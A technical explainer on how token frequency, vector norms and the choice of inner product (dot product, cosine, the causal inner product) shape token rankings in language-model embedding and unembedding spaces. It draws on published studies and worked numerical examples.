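A dot-product search favours tokens of medium frequency in the early OLMo-1B and rare tokens in GPT-2 and BERT. A search through the untied OLMo's input embeddings depends much less on vector length, although lengths of 0.8 and 1.0 still differ enough to reorder tokens with similar cosines.

The extreme cases in GPT-2 are glitch tokens, strings that have their own vocabulary entry but hardly ever appeared in the training text. They can arise when the vocabulary is built from different text than the model is trained on. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reprints a list of 141 of them, including online usernames such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and fragments of web-shop code such as "quickShipAvailable". Many never occur in a nine-billion-token dataset modelled on GPT-2's training data. The paper finds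 that many of the longest vectors in GPT-2 small belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens, although some glitch tokens have short vectors. The mechanism above allows both outcomes, since a token that never occurs gets only pushes, and its final length depends on how strong they are relative to weight decay.

The same paper measured how much vector length matters in a search related to the dot product. For each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, it projected every token vector onto the subspaces that the head reads from and writes to, and ranked the tokens by the length of the projection. The rank correlation between the original and projected lengths averaged 0.73, and centring the tokens first reduced it only to 0.61. The uncentred lists would have contained many of the same long, rare tokens whatever the head did.

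Greater length can only raise a vector in a ranking by projection length, because that length is never negative. In a dot-product search against a single direction, it can also lower the vector, because dot products can be negative. Suppose all the vectors in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens have the same length except for one that is 20% longer, and the query is a random direction. The longer vector is about eight times as likely as any other to reach the top ten, and the same is true of the bottom ten, so we can infer little about the query from finding it at either end.

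For some queries in GPT-2 small, long vectors consistently rank low. One such query is β, the bias that the final LayerNorm adds to every hidden state. *Measuring Affinity* found a strong negative correlation between the length of a token's vector and its dot product with β, so many of the longest vectors rank near the bottom of that search. Rare tokens in GPT-2 thus have long vectors that lie towards the negative end of the frequency direction, and both properties affect every search. When a query has a positive component along that direction, the tokens' position along it lowers their dot products, offsetting any boost from their length.

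The shared offset μ, the average token vector, is also consistent with this. In GPT-2 small, its cosine with β is −0.43. The average weights every token equally and most of the vocabulary is rare, so μ mostly reflects tokens that training has pushed away from the typical hidden state.

### Evidence for a frequency direction

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found the link between β and frequency in BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2 small, the dot product of β with a token's vector had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the token's frequency. β therefore gives common tokens a fixed advantage in every context.

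To see how much the models relied on β, Kobayashi and colleagues removed it and compared the average predictions with the word frequencies in the training text. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. In GPT-2 small, the divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83 because the model gave too little probability to common words. It rose to 0.34 in GPT-2 medium, but only to 0.17 in the large and XL versions.

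One might conclude that larger models have no strong frequency direction, but a year later Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, found evidence against that. They started from the formula for a token's log-probability, log P(y | h) = h·u_y − log Z, and averaged it over many contexts. With h̄ for the average final hidden state, this gives

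average log P(y | h) = h̄·u_y − average log Z.

The last term is the same for every token, so a token's average log-probability depends only on its dot product with h̄. The average hidden state is therefore a frequency direction in any model with a softmax output. In models with the bias β, β is part of h̄, which explains Kobayashi and colleagues' finding. Larger models could build the rest of h̄ in their layers and rely less on the bias. Models with RMSNorm usually have no such bias, so they have to build all of h̄ in their layers.

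The equation above is exact, but it applies to a token's average log-probability, while the token's frequency corresponds to the logarithm of its average probability. The two can differ greatly for tokens that are almost impossible in most contexts and likely in a few. For example, if a token has a probability of 10% in one context out of 1,000 and 1 in 10 million in the rest, its average probability is about 1 in 10,000, but its average log-probability corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10 million. Cho and colleagues treat the two quantities as approximately equal, which works best for tokens whose probability varies little, and then test how well the approximation holds.

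For each of several models, a linear regression used the tokens' unembedding vectors to predict the logarithm of each token's average probability over 8,192 Wikipedia passages. The regression explained 89% of the variation in GPT-2 and GPT2-XL, 86% in Pythia 2.8B and 88% in GPT-J. A regression on random targets explained almost nothing. The frequency direction is therefore as clear in GPT2-XL as in the smallest GPT-2, although removing β hardly matters in GPT2-XL. Because the regression could fit any direction, this result shows that a good frequency direction exists but not that it is exactly h̄.

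In the two untied models, the input embeddings also predicted the average output probabilities, explaining 81% of the variation in Pythia and 66% in GPT-J. The derivation does not explain this, because the softmax does not use input embeddings. Token frequency may therefore also affect a search through input embeddings, even where the embeddings have nearly equal lengths.

Cho and colleagues then tested whether a token's position along the direction controls its probability. They moved the vectors of ten randomly chosen tokens along the fitted direction to make the tokens up to 20 times more or less probable. On average, the resulting probability missed the target by a factor of about 1.2 in GPT-2, 1.4 in GPT-J and 1.9 in GPT2-XL, compared with 3.0 when they changed nothing. The other tokens' probabilities changed very little. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, although the adjustment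 was less precise in GPT2-XL.

Giving token vectors equal lengths doesn't remove the effect of frequency on a dot product, because the vectors' directions also reflect frequency. Kamoda and colleagues studied the first layer of GPT-2 small, where a normalisation step gives all token vectors nearly the same length. Part of each attention head's score for a token doesn't depend on the other words in the text. It is the dot product of the token's vector and a fixed vector. In one head, this product had a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so the head gave extra attention to rare tokens. In another head, the correlation was −0.31.

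A model's frequency direction also changes with further training. After Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation between β's dot products and word frequencies in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. The correlation with word frequencies in the original training text fell from 0.78 to 0.73. The same query could therefore give a different list after fine-tuning, even if its concept has not changed.

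### How a query picks up a frequency component

Subtracting one average hidden state from another removes only the bias towards common tokens that the two averages share. If one average comes from technical texts and the other from casual conversation, they can still differ along the frequency direction, because technical text contains more rare words.

Differences between token vectors have the same weakness. Suppose a researcher subtracts the vectors of English words from those of their French translations in a model trained mostly on English. The French words are rarer in the training text, so the resulting direction probably points partly towards rare tokens in general. A dot-product search with it could then return rare tokens unrelated to French. Choosing pairs with similar frequencies would help, but a researcher with only a dozen single-token pairs may have too few to choose from.

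In a model like GPT-2, token frequency also enters through the bias term β·u_y. A search includes this term when it passes a decoder vector through the whole final LayerNorm, and the term raises the scores of common tokens regardless of the feature.

### Is frequency in the ranking an error?

For a context-side direction v at the last layer, the frequency terms accurately describe the direction's effect. The score v·u_y is the change in token y's logit when v is added, whether that change comes from the token's meaning, the length of u_y or its position along the frequency direction. If v contains part of h̄, adding it favours common tokens, and a measure that hid this would misrepresent the model's output.

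The models also need this frequency information to predict well. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed β from GPT-2 small, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 19.4 to 65.9. In GPT-2 XL, where β plays a smaller role, it rose only from 11.4 to 12.1. A moderate reduction did little harm in the larger models. For example, halving β in GPT-2 large made the generated text slightly more varied and raised perplexity only from 12.7 to 12.9. So frequency can be partly separated from the rest of what the model has learned.

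A large rise in a rare token's logit may still leave the token unlikely, because frequency also affects the logits before v is added. If a common word has a probability of 1 in 1,000 in some context and a rare word has a probability of 1 in a million, the rare word's logit is 6.9 lower. To make the rare word more likely than the common one, v must raise its logit by at least 6.9 more. Adding v to real hidden states and looking at the resulting probabilities is a better way to predict the output than looking at the logit changes alone.

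Someone who wants to know what concept a direction represents has more reason to treat frequency as a distraction. A rare token with a very long vector may top the list for many unrelated directions. Its logit would change a lot in each case, but the reader learns almost nothing about any one direction from seeing the token there. A list full of words like "the" and "of" may only show that v has a component along h̄.

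One remedy is to subtract the frequency component from v and repeat the search. If the theme of the list survives, it didn't depend on that component. If the theme disappears, v may have represented little besides frequency, but frequency may also be part of the concept. Formal language, for example, uses rarer words than casual speech, so removing the frequency component from a formality direction would also remove part of what makes language formal. The subtraction also doesn't change the lengths of the token vectors.

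The dot product can't be defended on grounds of accuracy when w is a token-side direction, such as the French-minus-English one, because w·u_y is not a change in any logit. If a rare token ranks high because of its vector's length or its position along f, that rank doesn't indicate what the model would predict.

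## What does cosine similarity discard, and does training fix its values?

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a token's vector, so it discards how strongly the token's logit responds to the direction, along with anything else the length encodes. It depends only on angles, which the model's predictions don't determine. Architecture and training favour some angles over others, though largely for reasons unrelated to meaning.

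### What dividing by the norm loses

Suppose two token vectors, of lengths 1 and 2, both have a cosine of 0.3 with a context-side direction v of length 10 at the last layer. Adding v to the hidden state raises their logits by 3 and 6, so the second token's probability relative to the first rises about 20-fold. Cosine still ranks the two tokens equally, because it is proportional to the logit change per unit of token length. That may be enough to label a direction, but it is misleading for predicting the output.

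The usual argument for cosine is that a vector's length carries different information from its direction. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) treat the length of a word's vector as the word's importance and the direction as its meaning, so that cosine compares only meanings. Most of the evidence for this division comes from older word embeddings, not from the unembedding vectors of language models.

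### Norm as information gain

A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied a common way to train such vectors, skip-gram with negative sampling. It learns a word vector e_w and a context vector c_w for every word w. Training makes e_w·c_x high when x often appears near w, compared with words drawn at random. If training succeeds perfectly, the probability of finding x near w is

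P(x | w) ∝ q(x) exp(e_w·c_x),

where q is the distribution of the random words. Apart from the factor q(x), this is the softmax of a language model, with e_w in the place of the hidden state h and c_x in the place of the unembedding vector u_y.

Oyama and colleagues define a word's information gain, KL(w), as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the words that appear near w and the words of the whole corpus. In their main corpus "the" has an information gain of 0.04, because almost anything can appear near it, while the rare word "rajonas" has 11.31. The derivation that links this quantity to length has four steps:

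1. Take the logarithm of the softmax's normalising sum as a function of the word vector. Its matrix of second derivatives is G, the covariance of the context vectors under the predicted distribution.
2. For two word vectors e and e′ that are close together, a second-order expansion gives 2KL ≈ (e − e′)ᵀG(e − e′), where KL is the divergence between their predictions.
3. Let e′ be the vector that would predict the overall word frequencies. No word has exactly this vector, but ē, the average word vector weighted by frequency, approximates it.
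4. The result is 2KL(w) ≈ (e_w − ē)ᵀG(e_w − ē).

The right-hand side is the squared length of the centred vector, with G as the inner product. The ordinary squared norm is proportional to it only if ē is near zero and G is roughly the same in every direction.

In a small example, the approximation is close for a short word vector but poor for a longer one. Suppose there are only two context words, equally common, with the one-dimensional vectors 1 and −1. Then ē = 0 and G = 1. For a word vector of 0.5, twice the information gain is 0.22 and the formula gives 0.25. For a word vector of 2, the values are 1.21 and 4. The derivation therefore can't guarantee a good fit for the most informative words, so the fit for those words has to be measured.

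Oyama and colleagues trained 300-dimensional vectors on text8, a corpus of 17 million words. Among the 1,820 words that occur more than 1,000 times, a linear fit between information gain and the raw squared norm explained 83% of the variation. The fit explained only about 40% when they replaced information gain with the negative logarithm of the word's frequency, so vector length did not just reflect rarity. With the full formula, the fitted slope was 1.38, compared with a predicted 1. Estimating e′ from "the", "of" and "and" instead of from ē brought the slope to 0.91.

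The relationship also appears only after enough training. On a Wikipedia corpus, it held after 100 passes through the text but not after ten, when words with fewer than 100 occurrences had short vectors. Insufficient training may also explain why rare tokens had short unembedding vectors in the early OLMo-1B measurements.

Frequency also matters, because a rare word's neighbours will look unlike the corpus as a whole by chance alone. A word that occurs ten times, for example, has at most 200 neighbours within ten positions on either side. To correct for this, Oyama and colleagues shuffled the corpus ten times, which removes all real information about neighbours, and subtracted the average information gain that remained. Retraining the vectors on shuffled text would have taken too much computation, so for squared norms they subtracted the third percentile among words of similar frequency.

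They then tested whether the corrected norm identifies informative words. One test measured how often a random proper noun has a larger norm than a random verb or adjective, where guessing would score 50%. In the other, they took pairs such as "cat" and "munchkin" and predicted that the word with the smaller norm was the broader one.

| Test | Raw squared norm | Corrected squared norm |
|---|---|---|
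| Proper nouns against verbs | 65.6% | 84.2% |
| Proper nouns against adjectives | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| Broader word, when it is the more common of the pair | 94.1% | 75.9% |
| Broader word, when it is the rarer of the pair | 24.9% | 61.8% |

The 24.9% is far below chance, so the raw norm mostly tracked frequency in this test. Some information beyond frequency remains after the correction, though 61.8% is a modest result.

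In a language model, the hidden state h takes the place of e_w, so the same mathematics applies to it. The length of h, suitably measured, then reflects how far the predictions in a given context differ from the average predictions. This doesn't imply that the length of u_y reflects how informative token y is.

Even for hidden states, the evidence is weak. On 2,000 sentences, the raw squared norm explained 56% of the variation in information gain in RoBERTa, 18% in BERT, 11% in Llama 2 and 5% in GPT-2. Rescaling with G raised the figure to 43% for GPT-2 but cut it to 20% for RoBERTa and almost nothing for BERT. Oyama and colleagues also report correlations of 0.81 to 0.98 computed without subtracting the means, but two unrelated positive quantities can also produce values that high. It is plausible that unembedding norms measure informativeness, but this work doesn't test it.

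### Cosine and frequent words

A measure can still depend on frequency after dividing by length. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, compared cosines in BERT with human judgements. Their first dataset contains about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". Experts labelled whether the word means the same in both. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the word's hidden states over the last four layers, then took the cosine between the two averages.

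More frequent words had lower cosines. Frequency alone explained 13% of the variation in cosine among pairs with the same meaning and 14% among pairs with different meanings. The trend remained after controlling for the number of dictionary senses, whether the word was a noun or a verb, and whether it had the same form in both sentences. Zhou and colleagues classified pairs with cosines above 0.8 as having the same meaning, a threshold they had tuned on the training data. In the most frequent tenth of the pairs, the experts had labeled 54% as having the same meaning, but only 25% had cosines above 0.8.

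A lower threshold for common words would narrow that gap, so the two percentages overstate how much information cosine has lost. A second dataset, in which crowd workers rated the similarity of two words in context from 1 to 10, gives a better sense of the loss. Frequent words again had lower cosines than their ratings would predict, but adding frequency to a regression that predicted the ratings from cosine raised the share of variation explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a linear correction for frequency can't solve the problem.

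They suspect that the hidden states of frequent words are more spread out. They took ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and found the smallest sphere that contained each word's ten hidden states. The sphere's radius correlated with log-frequency at 0.62. Their formal argument for why this lowers cosines covers only two dimensions, and they acknowledge that it doesn't explain why different occurrences of the same frequent word have low cosines with each other.

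Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, attribute the underestimation to vector length instead. In BERT, the norm of a word's average hidden state rises with log-frequency, with a correlation of 0.38 for ordinary words and 0.17 for stop words such as "the". They shrink the norms of frequent words before dividing by them. This cut the slope of the frequency trend in similarity by 52% for pairs with the same meaning and 57% for the rest. Recall of same-meaning pairs rose from 75% to 84%, while precision fell from 64% to 61%.

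This doesn't establish that length is the cause. Lengthening a vector increases its dot product and its norm by the same factor, so the cosine doesn't change. The correction multiplies each cosine by a factor that depends on the word's frequency and on whether it is a stop word. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues fitted that factor to the human labels, and any factor that rises with frequency would flatten the trend.

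Both studies compare hidden states with other hidden states, and neither reports that common tokens rank too low in a neighbour list. Zhou and colleagues measured the spread between occurrences of the same word, but each token has only one unembedding vector, so there is no such spread to measure. The link between vector length and token frequency can also reverse between two spaces of the same model. As tokens become more common, BERT's token embeddings get shorter while its average hidden states get longer.

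Evidence from static word vectors applies more closely to unembedding vectors. According to *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016), words of similar frequency have a higher cosine than their meanings warrant, and some words have high cosines with many others. The same could happen with unembedding vectors, because two rare tokens share a component along the frequency direction, which raises their cosine regardless of what they mean.

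### The same predictions with different angles

A cosine's value depends on the choice of coordinates, whether or not it matches human judgement. The full change of coordinates that Park and colleagues identified replaces every u_y with Au_y + δ, where δ is any fixed vector, and every h with A⁻ᵀh. The matrices cancel as before, and δ adds the same amount to every logit in a given context, so no probability changes.

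In this invented example, the first coordinate of four token vectors separates English from French, and the second separates masculine from feminine. The hidden state h is (1, 1). A halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, and δ is (1, 0). The change turns h into (2, ½). Cells with an arrow show the values before and after the change.

| Token | Vector | Norm | Cosine with "king" | Logit | Probability, before and after |
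|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (2, 2) → (2, 4) | 2.83 → 4.47 | 1 → 1 | 4 → 6 | 0.879 |
| queen | (3, −1) → (2.5, −2) | 3.16 → 3.20 | 0.45 → −0.21 | 2 → 4 | 0.119 |
| roi | (−3, 1) → (−0.5, 2) | 3.16 → 2.06 | −0.45 → 0.76 | −2 → 0 | 0.002 |
| reine | (−2, −2) → (0, −4) | 2.83 → 4.00 | −1 → −0.89 | −4 → −2 | 0.0003 |

Every logit rises by 2, so the probabilities stay the same. But the nearest neighbour of "king" changes from "queen", which shares its language, to "roi", which shares its gender. The vector for "king" was shorter than the one for "queen" and is now longer. Centring the new vectors removes δ but can't undo A. The centred cosines with "king" are −0.63 for "queen" and 0.63 for "roi", so "roi" is still closer.

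Cosine has the same weakness when the query is a context-side direction. Suppose v = (1, ½) becomes (2, ¼). Its dot products with "king" and "queen" go from 3 and 2.5 to 5 and 4.5, so "king" stays ahead by 0.5. Its cosines go from 0.95 and 0.71 to 0.55 and 0.70, which puts "queen" first.

The predictions do determine some lengths and angles. A token's centred logit is its logit minus the vocabulary's average logit in the same context. Over a sample of contexts, the standard deviation of a token's centred logit is a kind of length, and the correlation between two tokens' centred logits is a kind of cosine. Neither changes with A or δ. Centring the token vectors and using C, the covariance of the hidden states, as the inner product gives the same lengths and cosines. They depend on the sample of contexts, so legal documents could give different neighbours from recipes.

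The value of (e_w − ē)ᵀG(e_w − ē) also stays the same, because the changes in the word vectors and in G cancel. The raw norm that Oyama and colleagues used in their practical tests can change.

### When the training objective leaves cosines free

The predictions alone don't fix the angles, but a training objective can include more than predictions. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out the consequences for recommender models simple enough to solve exactly. The data form a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item, recording who consumed what. The model approximates X by XBCᵀ. The rows of XB are the user vectors, the rows of C are the item vectors, and the predicted score of an item for a user is their dot product. Steck and colleagues compare two objectives:

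1. ‖X − XBCᵀ‖² + λ‖BCᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XBCᵀ‖² + λ(‖XB‖² + ‖C‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term is the prediction error, and the second is the regulariser, a penalty of strength λ on large values.

Multiplying B by any invertible diagonal matrix D and C by D⁻¹ stretches some coordinates of the user vectors and shrinks the same coordinates of the item vectors. The product BCᵀ stays the same. The first objective depends only on that product, so every D gives an equally good solution, but the cosines between item vectors differ from one solution to another.

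The second objective penalises the two sets of vectors separately, which removes the choice of scale. Suppose one user and one item each have a single coordinate, p and q, and their product has to be 6. The penalty p² + q² is 37 for 1 and 6, 13 for 2 and 3, and reaches its minimum of 12 when both are √6. Both objectives still allow rotations, but these don't change any cosine.

When there are as many dimensions as items, the first objective allows a choice of D that makes all the item vectors perpendicular, so any two different items have a cosine of 0, however similar their audiences. Another choice of D gives very different item similarities but the same predictions. The perpendicular item vectors all have length 1, so cosine still ranks the items for any given user exactly as the dot product does, even though it is no longer useful for comparing items with each other.

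Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, using 50-dimensional vectors. Three moderate rescalings of one trained model gave visibly different patterns of item similarity. They compared these patterns with the true clusters by eye, and leave open whether the unique solution of the second objective gives the best similarities. In the small example, p and q are equal because of how the penalty adds them up, not because of anything about the user or the item.

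An untied language model has the same diagonal freedom at the learned gain γ of its final normalisation. Dividing each γ_j by D_j and multiplying coordinate j of every unembedding vector by D_j changes neither the logits nor the architecture. Cosines between the stored unembedding vectors therefore depend on how training happened to divide the scale between γ and the vectors. Multiplying the gain into the vectors removes this dependence, because γ⊙u_y is the same for every D. In a tied model, the token vectors also serve as inputs, so rescaling them would usually change the predictions.

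Weight decay resembles the second objective in that it shrinks each weight separately. But it acts on the weights that produce the hidden states, whereas the second objective penalises the user vectors themselves. Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar or worse problems, because different layers can have different regularisation, but they tested only linear models.

### Gauge freedom in trained networks

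Physicists use "gauge freedom" for a choice of coordinates that affects nothing measurable. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applies the term to hidden states. Cain trained two small image classifiers, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10 photographs, then multiplied one layer's hidden states by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse. The classifications stayed identical, but the cosine similarity between two images' hidden states changed by an average of 0.13 for the digits and 0.05 for the photographs.

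The lists of each image's ten nearest neighbours changed too. For the digits, about 16% of the neighbours changed. Cain says roughly 28%, but that misreads the overlap score of 0.72, which is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of images in either list. Two lists of ten with that score share about 8.4 images. For the photographs, Cain also varied the ratio between the matrix's largest and smallest stretch. At a ratio of 1, the matrix is a rotation and the neighbours stay the same. At a ratio of 20, 37% of the images had a different nearest neighbour.

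One of Cain's suggestions is to agree on a standard set of coordinates, for instance by whitening. This makes results reproducible, but it can also change them a lot. The variances of the digit classifier's hidden states ranged from 0.015 to 36.6 across directions, so whitening stretches one direction about 49 times as much as another. In the other classifier, a ratio less than half as large changed over a third of the nearest neighbours.

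Cain chose the matrices and applied them to a single layer of models that aren't transformers. The experiments measure how much the cosines could differ without affecting predictions. The cosines may differ much less between models that people actually train.

### What the architecture and the optimiser settle

A transformer can't absorb most choices of A unless its design changes, because its normalisation layers depend on length. A rotation leaves the divisor in RMSNorm unchanged, so *SliceGPT* (2024) can rotate a model's weights without affecting its output. *QuaRot* (2024) notes that the gain must first be absorbed into the neighbouring weights. A matrix that stretches some directions more than others would change the divisor by different factors for different hidden states, and fixed weights in the next layer couldn't compensate.

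Models with LayerNorm have much the same restriction. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm as RMSNorm by absorbing the mean subtraction and the gain into the adjacent layers.

Rotating all the vectors together does not change their cosine similarities. Yamagiwa and colleagues give an example from static vectors, where "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485 both before and after a rotation, although their individual coordinates look completely different.

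If the gains stay separate, even fewer changes preserve the model. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that the only rotations or reflections that preserve an RMSNorm model in this case are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs, provided no two coordinates have the same gains in every layer. He checked five public models and found no such pair. Reordering coordinates and flipping their signs also leaves cosines unchanged.

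So after folding and centring, the cosines between a trained transformer's unembedding vectors have definite values that rotating the model can't change. But Sweeney's result concerns changes to a model's parameters, and he says it doesn't show that the input–output behaviour determines the hidden states. Anyone can obtain any A by inserting an extra linear layer before the unembedding, which changes the cosines but not the predictions. The only objection to such a model is that nobody builds transformers with that extra layer.

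The optimiser and the starting values narrow the choice even when the objective doesn't. Suppose we train p and q from the earlier example until their product is 6, with no penalty on their size. Plain gradient descent with very small steps increases p² and q² by the same amount, so p² − q² keeps its starting value. If both start at 0.1, they end at about 2.45 each. If they start at 3 and 0.1, they end at about 3.46 and 1.73. From that same unequal start, an idealised version of Adam that moves both by equal steps would preserve p − q instead, and would end at about 4.30 and 1.40. All three results fit the target equally well. Weight decay would slowly pull the unequal pairs towards equal sizes.

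Language models usually start from random weights with about the same spread in every direction, which makes extreme stretches like some of Cain's less likely to arise by accident. Training from existing weights also tends to keep their coordinates. Sweeney found that fine-tuned descendants of the same base model retained between 96.2% and 100% of their coordinate positions, whereas models from separate pretraining runs matched on only a small subset of coordinates.

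Training can produce good coordinates. In the skip-gram vectors, the raw squared norm tracked information gain closely, although the theory guarantees this only for a norm measured with G. If training had stretched the vectors arbitrarily, the raw norm would probably have fitted much worse. The language models were less consistent, and measuring with G helped a great deal in GPT-2 but hurt in RoBERTa. Each model therefore has to be tested, as Park and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, to see whether ordinary angles between its unembedding vectors follow meaning. Two developers whose models make the same predictions could still get different neighbour lists from cosine if they used different optimisers or weight decay.

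## What is the causal inner product, and what does it do to a token ranking?

The causal inner product of two token-side vectors a and b is aᵀΣ⁻¹b, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues derived this formula from an assumption about the vocabulary, an arbitrary choice of scale, and the requirement that independent concepts be at right angles.

For a token-side direction w, the causal inner product ranks tokens by how much their logits would rise if someone added Σ⁻¹w to the final hidden state. For a context-side direction, it gives the same order as the dot product when used correctly.

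### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues treat a concept as something about the output that can change while everything else stays the same. Each concept has two values, such as male and female. They describe a concept by listing counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that value, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". The order within a pair matters because it distinguishes male to female from female to male. They also assume that a word alone determines the value, so "king" always counts as male.

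Two concepts are causally separable if a word exists for every combination of their values. Male to female and English to French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover the four combinations. English to French and English to Russian are not, because the same word can't be changed to both French and Russian. The definition compares only two concepts at a time. Requiring a word for every combination of many concepts would be too strict, because just 15 concepts with two values each have 32,768 combinations, more than the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-2's vocabulary.

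Word pairs can be ambiguous. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) points out that "king" and "queen" also differ in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem, since "actor" and "actress" share only the change of gender with "king" and "queen". Other concepts have no suitable pairs. Truthfulness is an example, because no single token makes the sentence "The earth is flat" untrue.

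### One concept, two representations

The token-side representation of a concept is a direction w such that the difference between the two words' vectors in every pair is a positive multiple of w. So u_queen − u_king must point in the same direction as u_woman − u_man, but their lengths can differ. For any hidden state h, the log-odds of the second word over the first are then αh·w, where α is a positive number that depends on the pair.

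The context-side representation of a concept is defined using pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England, " and "She is the monarch of England, ". The second context should make female words more likely relative to male ones, without changing the odds of French over English or of any other separable concept. If subtracting the first context's hidden state from the second's gives a positive multiple of the same direction v for every such pair, then v represents the concept on the context side.

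These definitions determine some dot products between the two sides. Moving from hidden state h₀ to h₁ changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by (h₁ − h₀)·(u_queen − u_king), which has to be positive. It changes the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by (h₁ − h₀)·(u_roi − u_king), which has to be zero. Therefore

v_gender·w_gender > 0 and v_gender·w_language = 0,

and the second condition holds for every other concept that is separable from gender. Adding more and more of v_gender to a hidden state steadily raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves those of "roi" over "king" where they were. Nothing so far depends on a chosen inner product, because each dot product pairs a context-side vector with a token-side one.

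The two conditions determine the direction of v_gender if there are enough separable concepts. In d dimensions, that means d − 1 concepts whose token-side directions, together with w_gender, span the whole space. For LLaMA-2-7B, where d is 4,096, that is 4,095 concepts.

### Why right angles connect the two sides

Park and colleagues call an inner product aᵀMb causal if w₁ᵀMw₂ = 0 whenever w₁ and w₂ are the token-side representations of two separable concepts. They prove that multiplying a concept's token-side representation by such an M gives its context-side representation, up to length.

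Mw_gender points in the same direction as v_gender because it meets both of the conditions that fix that direction. Its dot product with w_gender, w_genderᵀMw_gender, is positive because an inner product gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Its dot product with w_language is zero because of the right-angle requirement.

Conversely, if Mw_gender equals v_gender, then w_languageᵀMw_gender = w_language·v_gender = 0. Requiring right angles is therefore the same as requiring M to convert one representation into the other. The conversion is useful because researchers can collect word pairs from a dictionary, but it's hard to find pairs of contexts that differ in exactly one respect.

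### Deriving the inverse covariance

In principle, someone could find M by measuring the directions of thousands of concepts and solving for an inner product that puts every separable pair at right angles. Park and colleagues considered this infeasible and looked for a property of the vocabulary to use instead.

The derivation of the causal inner product assumes that if two concepts are separable, the scores v₁·u_y and v₂·u_y are independent for a token y drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Learning that a random word is French, for example, should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The token is drawn from the vocabulary rather than from text because separable concepts can still occur together in real text. Uniform sampling also gives a glitch token that never occurs in the training text as much weight as "the".

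The derivation needs only that the two scores are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence. For example, French words carry grammatical gender more often than English ones, so language and gender are probably not independent. They can still be uncorrelated if masculine and feminine words balance out.

The inverse covariance then follows in four steps:

1. Take d concepts that are all separable from each other and whose token-side directions span the space. Scale each direction so that wᵀMw = 1, and make them the columns of a matrix G. The right-angle requirement becomes GᵀMG = I, where I is the identity matrix, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
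2. The matching context-side directions are the columns of MG. The covariance of two concepts' scores over the vocabulary is w_iᵀMΣMw_j, which the assumption sets to zero for different concepts. So GᵀMΣMG is a diagonal matrix. Call it D⁻¹.
3. By step 1, GᵀM = G⁻¹. Substituting this into step 2 gives Σ = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.
4. If D is the identity, then Σ = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, so M = Σ⁻¹.

The four invented word vectors from the cosine example illustrate the result. Suppose the whole vocabulary is "king" (2, 2), "queen" (3, −1), "roi" (−3, 1) and "reine" (−2, −2). Both male-to-female differences are (1, −3), and both English-to-French differences are (−5, −1). The ordinary dot product of these two directions is −2, so they are not quite at right angles, and the female direction points slightly towards English.

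The vocabulary's variances are 6.5 and 2.5 along the two coordinates, with a covariance of 0.5. This gives Σ⁻¹w_gender = (0.25, −1.25), whose dot product with w_language is 0. The table compares the effect of adding Σ⁻¹w_gender to the hidden state with that of adding (0.4, −1.2), which is parallel to w_gender.

| Token | Logit change from (0.4, −1.2), parallel to w_gender | Logit change from Σ⁻¹w_gender |
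|---|---|---|
| king | −1.6 | −2 |
| queen | +2.4 | +2 |
| roi | −2.4 | −2 |
| reine | +1.6 | +2 |

Both vectors raise the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 4. But the first also lowers the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 0.8, which cuts the odds of French relative to English by more than half, while the second leaves those odds unchanged.

The derivation also shows when ordinary angles are good enough. If M = I were a causal inner product, step 1 would make the concept directions perpendicular and equal in length, and step 3 would place them along the principal axes of Σ, the perpendicular directions along which the token vectors vary without correlation. Concepts have no obvious reason to line up with those axes. But if the vocabulary varies equally in all directions, any set of perpendicular directions is a set of principal axes, and Σ⁻¹ ranks tokens the same way as the ordinary dot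 product.

### The scale that stays free

The matrix D in step 2 can have any positive numbers on its diagonal. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 entries to choose, and the right-angle requirement imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions, which leaves d free numbers, or 4,096 for LLaMA-2-7B. Park and colleagues set D to the identity and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing it.

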